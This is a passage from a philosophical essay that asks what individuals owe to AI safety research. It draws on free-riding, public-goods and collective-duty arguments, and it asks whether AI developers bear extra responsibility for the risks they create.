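Their objection to the free-riding argument is less obvious. Frederick's street needs a speed hump, and the residents have to pay for it themselves. He wants the hump but knows his neighbours will pay for it without him. He should chip in, because otherwise they have to cover his share. John, however, can't lighten the burden on people who took part in past trials, because they have already had their blood tests. His participation would help future patients instead.

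Some contributions to AI safety are like Frederick's. If ten donors have agreed to split a testing team's budget of £100,000, an eleventh would save each of them about £900. But most safety research has no fixed target, so an extra researcher means more research, and the existing researchers work as hard as before. By Schaefer and colleagues' reasoning, people who don't contribute to such research aren't free riders in the ordinary sense. But Simmons's lawn example suggests that Schaefer and colleagues may drop the charge of free riding too quickly. It is unfair of the resident to water her lawn, even though stopping wouldn't lighten her neighbours' burden.

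Schaefer and colleagues base the duty on public goods instead. They argue that medical knowledge is a public good that benefits us all, so we should all take part in research to support the system that produces it. They compare John to Daniel, whose car has a worn-out catalytic converter, the part that cleans the exhaust. Replacing it won't make pollution control cheaper for other drivers, but Daniel has benefited from the cleaner air their converters produce, so he should help keep it clean.

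Published safety research fits this argument well, even though companies do much of it, because a private company can produce a public good. Schaefer and colleagues mention a person who supports national defence by taking a job at a firm that makes bulletproof vests. The knowledge must be available to everyone, though, and they accept that an unreleased result isn't a public good. A volunteer who tests a company's model without pay could therefore reasonably ask whether the company will publish what she finds.

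The weak point is the step from "everyone benefits" to "everyone owes something", which Nozick rejected. Schaefer and colleagues give fireworks as an example of a public good, but a family who watch a display from their garden don't owe the organisers a contribution. Schaefer and colleagues could reply that fireworks aren't important enough, since they accept that nobody would have to take part in medical research if society could do nearly as well without it. But then they need to say how important a good has to be to create an obligation, and Klosko's conditions are the most developed answer.

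They hold that the duty is only pro tanto, so John may refuse if the trial conflicts with a sincere religious belief about his body or would be too great a burden. He also doesn't have to join every trial. Similarly, scholars who benefit from peer review should review a fair share of other people's papers, but they may turn some requests down, and no formula fixes the number. It also doesn't matter if the trial finds that the new treatment is useless, as long as it was worth running given what people knew beforehand. The same would be true of a sensible safety project that produced nothing useful.

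Schaefer and colleagues propose changing what people expect of one another. At present, John can refuse a trial simply because he doesn't want to join. They want him to join unless he has a good reason not to, although they don't want the law to force him. Advertisements would say "do your part", as recycling campaigns do, instead of calling research subjects "everyday heroes", which implies that they are going beyond their duty. Schaefer and colleagues hope for success like that of voter turnout campaigns, which they say have helped convince 90% of Americans that voting is a duty.

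In AI safety, this change would be reasonable for small requests. If a statistician uses other people's published tests of AI models, it is fair to expect a reason when she refuses to spend an afternoon checking someone else's, but it would be absurd to expect one from every statistician who doesn't change career. A new rule would also benefit some people more than others. Rennie (2011), in *Viewing Research Participation as a Moral Obligation*, asks who has the most to gain and the most to lose when taking part in medical research becomes a social obligation. AI companies would benefit from a public that felt obliged to test their products for free.

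### Do other good deeds count?

Suppose a nurse volunteers at a food bank and gives to Oxfam but has never done anything about AI. Schaefer and colleagues argue that giving to other causes doesn't make up for refusing to take part in medical research. They say that nobody could reliably keep track of all their good deeds. More importantly, they think we have separate duties in separate parts of life, so someone who has given a fortune to charity should still recycle her bottles. If AI safety is also a separate part of life, the nurse still owes something to it.

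*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* argues against Harris. It accepts that we should help people in need and repay the sacrifices others have made for the public good, but holds that we may choose when, where and how. On this view, medical research is one good cause among many and has no special claim on us. If that is also true of AI safety, the nurse has probably done enough already.

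Recycling is a persuasive example partly because it takes so little effort. We benefit from many public goods, including clean air, herd immunity, fair elections and free encyclopaedias. If each creates a separate duty, and nothing we do for one counts towards another, the total could become as demanding as the general duty to do good that Schaefer and colleagues reject as too demanding. We can all recycle, vote and pay our taxes, but nobody can spend a career on every public good she uses. Someone who spends her career on malaria has a good reason to turn down a job at a safety institute. So it makes sense to treat small contributions as separate duties while letting people choose where to make large ones.

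### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A medical trial mostly needs people's bodies, and often any healthy adult can take part. AI safety research needs skills that take years to learn, so a duty to do it in person would fall on very few people. That doesn't make the duty unfair. Some trials need patients with a particular disease, and Schaefer and colleagues compare these patients to the witness of a crime, who has to testify although other people don't. But a witness loses a few days, while an engineer who moves into safety research may give up a career she spent ten years building.

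Medicine also has committees that review each trial before it begins, and Schaefer and colleagues rely on them to make sure that the risks are reasonable and the research is worth doing. A person who wants to volunteer for AI safety has no equivalent, so she may have to judge for herself whether a project will reduce the danger or, like the chalk in Cappelen and colleagues' example, only help a company build something more powerful.

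She also may not have benefited from AI safety research yet. Vaccines and penicillin have already saved millions of lives, while the main benefit of AI safety research would be to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. Chan and Harris don't think it matters that a benefit is in the future. If a child will probably drown in your pool tomorrow unless you put up a fence, you should put one up today. Someone can also benefit from protection before she needs it, as a homeowner benefits from insurance even if her house never burns down.

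Disagreement about whether the danger is real matters more. In Klosko's example, the hostile neighbours have said they will attack. He asks whether there are strong, reasonable grounds for thinking that members of the community need the good, or should recognise that they do, so one sceptic can't cancel the scheme for everybody. But the scheme's supporters still have to make their case, and someone who has looked at the evidence on AI and remains unconvinced isn't cheating anyone by doing nothing.

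Many people never asked for AI. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko discusses people who say they don't want what the state provides, and he notes that rejecting a public good differs from rejecting something you could decline, because you receive the public good anyway. A woman who wishes nobody had built advanced AI still benefits if researchers stop it from killing her. But she can fairly point out that she wouldn't need their protection if other people hadn't built it.

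She couldn't say that about most diseases. *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* defends the duty in medicine by imagining an agreement. Good healthcare depends on continuing research, and none of us knows what care we will need, so taking part is like keeping to a contract based on mutual need. We don't know whom AI will harm either, but people drawing up a contract about AI could instead make the developers pay for safety research, or agree not to build the most dangerous systems.

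Making developers pay would also fit Simmons's idea of a fair share, on which those who get most from a scheme should carry most of its burden. A shareholder who has made a fortune from AI, and who would lose it if a disaster turned the public against the technology, gets far more from safety research than the nurse does. So the nurse can object to paying as much as he does, and on Klosko's third condition she would owe nothing to a scheme that shared its costs unfairly enough. (Developers may also owe more because they create the danger, which is a separate argument.)

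### Work, money, taxes or a vote?

Fairness is a poor basis for asking most people to do safety research themselves. The non-profit wants engineers to test models for five hours a week for three months. If an engineer values her time at $50 an hour, those 65 hours cost her $3,250, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's whole package would be worth to her. She might still give the time if she thinks the danger is much greater than they do, or if she enjoys the work. Klosko also points out that labour is an especially heavy burden to impose, because it disrupts people's lives and can come close to forced labour. Fairness does support smaller favours within the profession. A researcher who relies on other people's safety tests should help check new ones and report any dangerous flaw she finds.

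Money is easier to share out fairly than work, and in AI safety it can often pay for the work needed. Schaefer and colleagues point out that most British and American citizens meet their duty to defend their country by paying taxes for a volunteer army. They think medical research still needs people to take part in person, because paying enough subjects would cost too much and large payments might lead people to misunderstand the risks. They also cite an estimate that a typical study would take one year instead of four if 10% of cancer patients joined trials instead of 5%. AI safety already pays most of the people who do the work, and a salary for testing software doesn't raise the same worry about risk. However, senior researchers are hard to find at any salary.

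But each person's fair share is small. Spread evenly, the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $3 a year. The well-off should presumably pay more, but an engineer who earns $150,000 and gives away a tenth would cover the shares of nearly 5,000 people. If she has a duty to give that much, it must come from something other than fairness. Chan and Harris might object that her duty continues until the job is done, however much she has paid. But they base this on the duty of rescue as well as on fairness, and they accept that if fairness were the only reason, paying enough could settle what she owes.

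A tax would be fairer than voluntary gifts, because the generous would no longer have to pay for everyone else. It could also take more from companies and investors that profit from AI. An argument of Klosko's also applies to people who doubt that safety research is essential. He thinks that once a government provides things its citizens can't do without, such as defence, it may also ask them to help pay for less essential things, such as parks. Citizens who refuse must show that the government's services as a whole have become unfair or no longer benefit them. So a sceptic might have a duty to pay a tax that funds a safety institute, even without a duty to give to one directly.

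Nobody can set up such a tax alone, but most adults can vote for one or write to a politician in support, and neither takes technical skill. A woman who thinks the research is worth her share of the cost, and who doesn't donate only because other people don't, ought to support a fair tax because it removes her excuse. Her neighbour, who sincerely believes AI is harmless, can vote against the tax without being a free rider.

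## If the duty belongs to everyone together, what falls to each person?

No one can set up a tax or make advanced AI safe alone. If people have a duty to do such things, it seems to belong to all of them together, so it is unclear what each person has to do. In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Anne Schwenkenbecher describes a case based on a real accident. A motorcyclist is trapped under a car that has caught fire on one side, and ten passers-by see it happen. None of them can lift the car alone, but together they can raise it enough to pull him out without much danger to themselves.

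Surely they ought to save him. But a person can't have a duty to do what she is unable to do ("ought implies can"), and no passer-by can save him alone. So none of the ten individually had a duty to free him, even if they all walk on and he dies.

### Can a crowd have a duty?

Saying that the group had the duty works well enough for a company or a government, which can make a decision and act on it, but ten strangers on a pavement have no way of deciding anything as a group. Stephanie Collins, in *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, calls a group a "collective" if it has a procedure for making decisions, as a university does. A "coalition", such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are ready to work together for it. Any other set of people, including humankind, is a "combination". By these definitions, Anthropic is a collective, the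 people who work on AI safety are probably a coalition, and the eight billion people whom AI might endanger are a combination.

Collins argues that a group can have duties only if it can make decisions. She says that anyone who fulfils a duty earns moral credit, and that earning credit requires deciding to act for the reasons that make the act right. A group that can't make decisions therefore can't fulfil a duty, so it can't have one. The claim that fulfilling a duty always earns credit is doubtful. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives honest change only because it is good for business, does his duty without earning any. Collins could reply that he is at least capable of earning credit, while a crowd isn't.

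In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Bill Wringe defends the idea that humanity as a whole can have obligations. He imagines a sinking boat close to shore. If the passengers who can swim jump out, the crew can get everyone else to land, but one swimmer won't be enough, and there is no time to hold a meeting. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, they can't excuse themselves by saying they had never formed a group capable of making decisions. They could have saved the others, in the ordinary sense in which several people can lift a rock.

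That is persuasive for the boat, where each swimmer can see what to do, but humanity is much larger and more scattered. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) concluded that all humans together can't have a duty to stop climate change or end poverty, because they have so little chance of acting jointly. By that reasoning, they can't have a duty to make AI safe either.

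### What each passer-by has to do

Even if the crowd has no duty, the people in it may have duties to organise. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins proposes that when only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, individuals should take steps towards forming one. Once formed, the group has the duty to act. At the roadside, this could mean shouting "You three take that side!" In a later book, she adds that people don't always need to be so organised. Sometimes each only has to respond sensibly to the others, as when someone sees two people straining at the bumper and goes to help.

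Schwenkenbecher objects that if people only have duties to contribute or organise, nobody has a duty to free the motorcyclist. She thinks the ten have that duty jointly, in the way that two musicians play a duet, so it belongs neither to any one of them alone nor to a separate entity.

Each person's part then depends on what the joint task needs. In another of Schwenkenbecher's examples, three people are available to lift a heavy table, but it takes exactly two, and a third would get in the way. They can't all have a duty to lift, and nothing determines which two should, so she says all three must see to it that two of them lift and the other keeps clear. A joint duty to make AI safe would similarly leave most people with no duty to do the research.

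Schwenkenbecher also thinks people facing a joint task should begin with what they could do together. Each passer-by would think, "The best thing is for us to lift the car, so I should go over there and get the others to help." She calls this "we-reasoning". A passer-by might instead think, "If enough others lift, I should lift too, and if they don't, I should call an ambulance." But if all ten wait for the others to start, nobody lifts, and nobody has broken the conditional duty to lift, because its condition was never met.

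Taking the first step toward the best collective solution is good advice when that step is as easy as crossing a road, but it would be poor advice to an engineer if it meant resigning to join a mass movement that doesn't exist yet. Schwenkenbecher, though, expects people to find out whether others are willing to help, which the engineer can do before she resigns. The duty also lapses if someone's part would be too great a burden or if she has more important obligations.

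Elizabeth Cripps writes about climate change, another harm that people cause together. Her thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, argues for a collective duty to set up a global institution to deal with it. In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), she considers three kinds of duty that individuals might have in the meantime: to promote collective action, to do what a fair scheme would require of them if one existed, and to help directly by reducing the harm or aiding its victims. She gives priority to promoting collective action.

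It is reasonably clear that a fair scheme for limiting climate change would require most people in rich countries to burn less fuel. A nurse who has never built an AI system has no comparable activity to cut back on. A fair scheme for AI safety might tax her a few dollars a year. She could give that amount voluntarily, but she would probably do more good by helping to get the scheme set up.

### The activist's perspective

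Björnsson thinks that people who campaign on problems such as climate change typically believe three things:

1. Together, we can largely solve the problem at an acceptable cost.
2. Because we can, we have a moral obligation to do so.
3. The reasons for that shared obligation also give each of us a prima facie obligation (one that better reasons can outweigh) to help as best we can, at least if there is a high enough chance of success.

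He makes sense of the second claim by extending his account of individual obligation to groups. Several people share an obligation to do something together if doing it is morally important and they would be sure to do it, in a normal way and not by a fluke, provided they all cared as much as others can properly demand. These demands apply to each member, so no group mind has to do the caring.

Some of his examples involve a gang of teenagers. If they all cared enough about an elderly neighbour's sleep, each would keep quiet near her window, and she would sleep without the teenagers planning anything together. If they had chased a cat up a tree, and it took two of them to put up a ladder, caring enough would lead them to organise. If only one of them is willing, she has no individual obligation to get the cat down, since she can't do it alone, but she may still share an obligation with the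 friends who refuse. The group fails to meet it because of her friends' indifference, so we can blame them and not her.

Björnsson aims to show that the activist's view is coherent, not that it is correct. But there is also a worry about its coherence. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2024), Vuko Andrić discusses accounts, including those of Collins, Schwenkenbecher and Björnsson, that derive a group's duty from its members' duties. If the group has its duty only because the members have theirs, it would be circular to define the members' duties as duties to help the group do its duty.

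A campaigner who says "You must help because humanity must make AI safe" can be reasoning in a circle. If humanity's duty is only a way of describing what each of us must do, it can't also be the reason we must do it. Björnsson's third claim mostly avoids this problem because he derives humanity's obligation and each person's from the same facts about the danger and what people could do about it. Igneski, in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, avoids it by treating the group's duty as basic and using it to explain the members' duties. But she then has to defend the idea, rejected by Collins, that an unorganised crowd can have a duty of its own.

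The choice between these accounts hardly matters to a passer-by deciding what to do, since on any of them she should go over to the car and call for help. The accounts differ mainly in how they describe the failure if nobody does. Collins would say that ten people each failed to organise or respond, and Schwenkenbecher can add that together they failed to save him.

### What would this mean for AI?

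Björnsson suggests that people who cared enough about climate change would vote for politicians who support climate laws, choose cleaner energy companies and pension funds, fly and drive less, offset their remaining emissions, and tell others about the danger. He points out that several of these take little or no sacrifice. Many also help solve the problem because their effects add up, since emissions fall if everyone burns less fuel.

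Few small acts add up in the same way for AI. If a million people gave up chatbots for a week, the companies would lose some revenue, but no model would become safer to release. The people who can make models safer are mostly researchers, company managers and officials. Everyone else mostly has to influence them, by voting, joining organisations that press for better rules, and supporting public bodies that test models. A shared duty would therefore probably require some political effort from most people, rather than any research. Someone with scarce skills might have to use them, just as the strongest person in a group lifting a car should take the heaviest corner.

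Many of the organisations people would need already exist. No fire brigade had reached the motorcyclist, but governments already fund research and regulate companies. Even Collins agrees that governments can have duties. In *Beyond Individualism*, she examines the idea that citizens of a rich and powerful state have duties as its members, including a duty to help it do more of what it should. She also thinks individuals should signal that they are willing to cooperate. A voter can do a little of both by asking a candidate what he would do about AI risk.

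Governments may not listen. Schwenkenbecher (2020) observes that states, companies and international bodies regularly fail to act on their duties, while ordinary citizens can still change things if they act together. Each government also faces the passer-by's problem on a larger scale, because a single country can't stop the others from building something dangerous. But a few governments can agree on a rule more easily than eight billion people can, and citizens can press their own government to start talking to the rest.

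Political help can also be useful without making success more likely. Björnsson allows that someone can help by making a solution cheaper, faster or fairer. A trade unionist who persuades her party to charge AI companies for safety testing, instead of taking the money from a hospital budget, has helped even if the testing would have gone ahead anyway.

### Can humanity solve the problem?

The activist's first claim is that we can largely solve the problem together. That is plausible for climate change, because we already know how to burn less fuel. But nobody knows how to guarantee that superintelligence would be safe, and doing so may be impossible.

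Wringe discusses Felix Pinkert's proposal that a group can do something only if its members have the right beliefs about how to do it. Either one pattern of action stands out and each member believes she must play her part in it, or the members can reach the goal in steps and believe that each step will lead to the next. Under this condition, humanity can't yet solve AI safety, because nobody knows the later steps. Wringe rejects the condition. But if ten people stood outside a locked vault without knowing the code, we wouldn't blame them for failing to open it, even though they were physically able to enter the right code on the keypad.

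Schwenkenbecher similarly thinks that people during the industrial revolution weren't jointly able to prevent global warming, because they didn't know that burning coal would cause it. With AI, our position is different, because many people already know about the possible danger and lack only a complete solution. The people outside the vault can at least look for the code, and they should do so if someone is suffocating inside.

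Much also depends on what we count as solving the problem. We may be unable to guarantee that superintelligence is safe, but we can probably lower the chance of a disaster, and Björnsson accepts that a shared goal can be a matter of degree. Humanity could also decline to build superintelligence until researchers know more, which would require everyone able to build it to hold off but wouldn't require any technical discovery.

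However, that kind of restraint fails if even one developer defects. Schwenkenbecher calls such cases "strict joint necessity", because success requires everyone who could contribute to do so. If ten companies could build a dangerous system and each had an independent 95% chance of holding off, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Safety research can succeed without everyone's contribution, much as herd immunity can survive some people refusing a vaccine.

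Distrust makes restraint harder still. Wringe reports Holly Lawford-Smith's claim that German soldiers in 1940 couldn't have overthrown Hitler because they had good reason not to trust one another. Wringe replies that they would have stopped him if they had all tried, so in one sense they could have. AI companies distrust one another too, but a chief executive can propose a slowdown in public without the soldiers' risk of being shot, and several have endorsed the idea. Distrust is therefore a much weaker excuse for the companies than for the soldiers.

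Disagreement may be a better excuse. Schwenkenbecher thinks a collective obligation can lapse if people reasonably disagree about which joint plan is best and can't easily settle it. Bostrom's models imply that launching superintelligence quickly is best in many cases, while Häggström wants nobody to build it without the world's consent. If their disagreement is reasonable, there may be no joint duty to pause on Schwenkenbecher's account. There may still be a duty to do what people on both sides have reason to want, such as finding out how dangerous a system is before releasing it.

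She also doubts that people have an all-things-considered duty to close the gap between promised and necessary emissions cuts together, because too few people may know about the gap or what would close it. This lack of knowledge is probably even greater for AI. But she thinks public information can give people the joint ability they lack, by showing them what they could achieve and what part each could play. Those who already understand the problem may therefore have to explain it to others before a wider duty can exist.

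### When other people do nothing

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that a person's duty to help others should not become more demanding because other people fail in theirs. She has to give up only as much as she would have to if everyone did their part. This is close to the £5 reasoning that Singer rejected, but Murphy is setting a limit on what she owes, not guessing what others will give.

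If every American paid a $3 annual share of the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, they would raise about $1 billion a year. If only some people pay, they can pay just their own shares and raise too little, or also cover the shares of those who don't.

| Americans who pay | Raised per year if each gives only $3 | Each payer's yearly bill to raise the full $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1 billion | $3 |
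| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $30 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $3,000 |

Murphy's limit is appealing in the bottom row, because it seems unfair to charge someone $3,000 a year when 999 of her neighbours won't pay $3, and her bill would rise every time another person dropped out. But the limit looks much worse in a version of Singer's pond where two children are drowning and two adults are nearby. One adult walks away, and the other pulls out one child. If saving one child was her fair share, the limit apparently permits her to let the second drown.

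A defender of Murphy could reply that we should measure the rescuer's share over her lifetime, so getting wet a second time is unlikely to take her past it. This reply works in most cases, but it fails if she has already given enough to charity to complete her lifetime share, because leaving the child would still be terrible. Fairness may limit what she owes to other helpers without limiting what she owes to someone in danger. An American who has paid her $3 isn't free riding on anyone, but if another $3 would clearly prevent a disaster, she should still give it.

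There may be no slack to take up in funding. According to the funders' bulletin, philanthropists will already give more than this budget in 2026, so a few rich people seem to have covered everyone else's share, if the budget is anywhere near large enough. They can't do the same for political support, because nobody may vote twice to make up for a neighbour who stays at home. Someone who wants to take up that slack has to persuade the neighbour to vote.

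Murphy's limit also doesn't excuse anyone from paying the first $3. Björnsson makes a similar point about climate change. If other people take more than their fair share of a common resource, that doesn't obviously entitle you to do the same. Things are different when one person's contribution is useless without the rest, as it is for someone alone beside the burning car.

Suppose three of the ten passers-by walk away. If raising the side of the car takes a force of 350 kilograms, each of the ten would have had to lift 35, but each of the remaining seven has to lift 50. If each lifts only their fair share of 35, together they lift 245 kilograms, the car stays where it is, and the man dies. So they should each lift 50 if they can do so without serious injury, even though they can fairly be angry with the three who left.

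If the seven can lift only 45 kilograms each, they are 35 kilograms short. They have no duty to lift the car, but they still have to shout after the other three, look for a jack and call the fire brigade. With AI, nobody knows how much effort safety requires, and some of the people who don't help sincerely believe that nobody is in danger. Those willing to help would need to get them to look at the evidence before blaming them for not contributing.

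## Do people who build AI owe more than others?

None of the ten passers-by caused the motorcyclist's accident. If one of them had been driving the car, we would expect more of her than of the other nine, and it would be wrong for her to leave after lifting only her fair share of the weight. People who build advanced AI may be more like the driver, because they help create the danger that safety research tries to reduce.

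### Five principles for sharing responsibility

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, give the most direct discussion of what individuals should do about the direction of AI. They focus on what people should do from now on rather than on who deserves blame for the past. They take five principles from the climate change debate and work out what each would imply for AI, without arguing that any of them is correct.

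The first principle is effectiveness, which gives responsibility to whoever can best act on it. That puts more responsibility on powerful governments and big companies than on most individuals, and more on well-placed individuals than on others. Persson and Hedlund don't settle whether excluding ordinary citizens altogether would be more effective. But they point out that a scheme won't work if the people affected by it think it grossly unfair, so effectiveness has to be combined with other principles.

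Equality could mean giving everyone the same responsibility, which is unrealistic when people differ so much in knowledge, power and money. It could also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way spreads AI's risks and benefits most evenly. Persson and Hedlund expect this to require bringing more kinds of people into decisions about AI, so citizens from groups that now have little say would take on more responsibility.

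Under the principle of desert, whoever made a mess should clear it up. Since the worst harms from AI haven't happened yet, Persson and Hedlund apply the principle to people who create risks of future harm. Companies and governments then owe more than most individuals, and people who work with AI owe more in their professional lives. They leave for later research whether an AI engineer must also be more careful than her neighbour about how she votes or which apps she buys. They also assign more responsibility to people who create potential benefits. That makes sense if responsibility is a kind of reward, but creating benefits is a strange reason to give someone a burden.

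Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to the effects of AI. In climate ethics, people often conclude that poor countries should carry less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund doubt that a similar approach would be wise for AI, because excusing a call-centre worker from responsibility could also become a reason not to listen to her. They would rather have the most able people guide AI for the benefit of the most vulnerable, who would take some part in the decisions.

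The last principle is ability. Being able to build a technology is no reason to build it, but once we agree that somebody should steer AI in a good direction, Persson and Hedlund think it's reasonable to say that anyone who can help should, as long as the burden on them isn't too great. They count knowledge of ethics or political science as a relevant ability, as well as technical skill. The drawback is that the principle gives more influence to people who already have plenty.

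Persson and Hedlund also argue that, whichever principle we choose, responsibility has to come with matching influence. It would be irrational for a club's members to make its board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make decisions about money. Similarly, a company that makes an engineer responsible for a model's safety has to let her delay its release. Persson and Hedlund therefore hope that giving vulnerable people more responsibility will pressure others into giving them more influence. That seems optimistic, since vulnerable people could easily end up with the blame and no influence.

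The other claim is that people can become more able to help. Nobody has a duty to do what she can't, but a person who can't help today may be able to learn. If there are good reasons for her to take on more responsibility, she may have a duty to learn about AI, and governments and other institutions may have a duty to help her.

AI companies and their staff owe more than the average citizen whether duties are assigned by effectiveness, desert or ability, but only desert bases this on what they have done. A retired programmer who has never worked on AI might be as able to help as someone at Anthropic, but she would owe less on the basis of desert because she hasn't put anyone in danger.

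### What do experts think?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated who is responsible for dealing with 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

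In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated seven kinds of actor's responsibility for AI risks on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One part of the study describes users' responsibility as "at most 'moderate'", though Saeri and colleagues later describe it as moderate to high for many risks.

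Several experts argued that developers are in the best position to prevent harm because they make the design choices that everything later depends on. Another expert thought that assigning responsibility to affected people could add to the harm, because they have so little power to change anything. That is a good reply to Persson and Hedlund's hope that responsibility will bring influence.

These ratings don't settle what anyone owes. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of how far an actor should lead, how capable it is and how much it contributes to the harm. A government could therefore get a 5 largely because it has the power to act. The experts also rated types of organisation, so Saeri and colleagues didn't ask them what an engineer should do when her employer fails.

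Expertise in AI risk isn't expertise in ethics. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility was "largely normative", meaning that more data wouldn't resolve it. Where experts agree about responsibility, their agreement is largely normative too. When the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Knowing far more about cancer than their patients didn't make the doctors right about what patients should know.

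### Endangering people and failing to help them

The best argument for expecting more of AI developers is that a duty not to endanger people is usually stricter than a duty to help them. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagines us hurrying to rescue five people from the sea. If we hear that someone else is in danger elsewhere, we may carry on and leave him to die. But if he is trapped on the road in front of us, we may not drive over him to reach the five.

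The biologist who became a schoolteacher did nothing to create the danger she left people in. Someone who makes AI models more powerful may be adding to the danger, so giving generously to a malaria charity doesn't excuse her. Saving one person doesn't entitle her to put another at risk, and the people she helps are mostly not the people she endangers.

An obvious difficulty is that we all endanger one another. Every car journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, but most of us think driving is permissible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive too. A defender of AI companies could say that AI will similarly benefit everyone through better medicine.

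A driver must have working brakes however useful her journey is, and AI development, if permissible at all, is presumably permissible only with reasonable precautions. Nobody yet knows what precautions would be enough for superintelligence, so those who want to build it must either help find out or wait until someone has. This gives them a duty to contribute to safety research that a nurse or a novelist doesn't have.

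A researcher might object that her own part is tiny. Suppose her work raises the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. If a risk that small doesn't oblige an outsider to spend a year removing it, it may seem too small for anyone to complain about when she adds it. But she is acting with thousands of colleagues, and together they may create a large risk. As with Parfit's two gunmen, each of them can share responsibility for the combined result. People at risk are also asking her not to endanger them, or to take proper care if she does, which is different from asking her for a year of free work.

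Taking proper care could involve several things:

- **Safety work.** She could build tests, fix faults or pay for others to do so. This has to reduce the risk she helped to create, which a better spam filter probably wouldn't.
- **Disclosure.** She may know about dangers that outsiders can't see. In a 2024 letter reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. A contract can't generally cancel a duty to warn people in serious danger, though if publishing a flaw would help attackers, she should tell a regulator instead.
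- **Refusal.** She could stay in her job but decline a particular task, such as switching off a monitoring system to meet a deadline.
- **Resignation.** She may have to leave if her work can't be made acceptably safe and nobody will let her do anything else.

The right choice for someone who builds AI depends on how much danger she causes and what she can change. Requiring her to resign over a risk would be strange if she could remove it by spending a week on a better test.

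### An engineer, an academic and a subscriber

The first case is an engineer at a leading AI company who makes training more efficient, so that the company can build a more powerful model with the same computers. She has the clearest duty of the three because she adds to the risk fairly directly, knows a lot about it and can raise objections inside the company. If she has read her employer's warnings about catastrophe, she can't easily plead ignorance.

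A university researcher who publishes a similar method might add even more to the risk, because every company can use it and she can't control what they do once the paper is out. Her duty therefore falls mostly before publication, when she should consider who is likely to use the method and whether she could test its dangers first or publish it alongside a safeguard. Persson and Hedlund's category of people who "work with AI" is too broad here, because it also includes a colleague who trains a small model to find tumours in X-rays. That colleague owes care to the patients whose scans the model will read, but she has done little to bring superintelligence closer.

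The third person pays $20 a month for a chatbot. If the company takes in $24 billion a year (an invented figure), her $240 is one part in 100 million of its revenue. She helps fund whatever the company does next, but she has no say in it and may not know what it is. She shouldn't use the chatbot to harm people, and she may owe something in fairness because she benefits from safety research. It would be a stretch to say she owes more because she endangers the world.

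Product designers fall between the academic and the subscriber. The software designer Andy Matuschak had many ideas for products built on language models. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) asks whether designing these products, or even discussing them in public, would increase AI risk enough to oblige him to stop. He had always treated it as "someone else's problem", and avoiding these models might now mean more or less giving up his career. He doesn't reach an answer in his notes. A sensible answer might depend on the product. A note-taking app mainly adds a little demand for the model, while a tool that lets an AI system move money creates a new danger, and its designer is responsible for making it safe.

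### Professional duties

Some professions write such duties into their codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code requires members to avoid harm and to report signs of danger in the systems they work on. If their managers do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle. The code also requires extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must either keep reassessing those risks or not deploy the system.

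Unlike doctors, AI engineers have no licence they can lose for breaking their profession's rules, and many have never joined the association. Its code can still remind them of duties they have anyway. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, must not be reckless or negligent, even in the pursuit of knowledge. If they wanted someone else to consider the consequences of their research, they would have to let that person supervise it closely, which few scientists would welcome.

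John Forge goes further in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), holding scientists responsible for some outcomes that they didn't foresee but should have. In his view, scientists are required not to do research that leads to harm, and encouraged to do research that prevents it. An AI researcher would then have a strict duty not to make dangerous systems, but only a good reason to work on safety. If she keeps building such systems, though, safety work is no longer optional, because it could help keep her research from leading to harm.

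### Is competition an excuse?

AI companies often explain their speed by pointing to their rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse this pressure in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Safety takes money and time, and a company that spends longer on it may lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who find it hard to switch. Many of the people who would suffer from an accident aren't the company's customers, so it bears only part of the harm. Customers also can't easily tell how safe a model is, and law and regulation may be too weak to correct these incentives. Each company may then spend less on safety than it would like, even if all of them would prefer to be careful together.

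This explains why companies take risks, but it doesn't show that taking them is acceptable. A restaurant isn't justified in serving spoiled meat just because the one next door does. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that outweighs the benefits of being first, companies have less reason to hurry.

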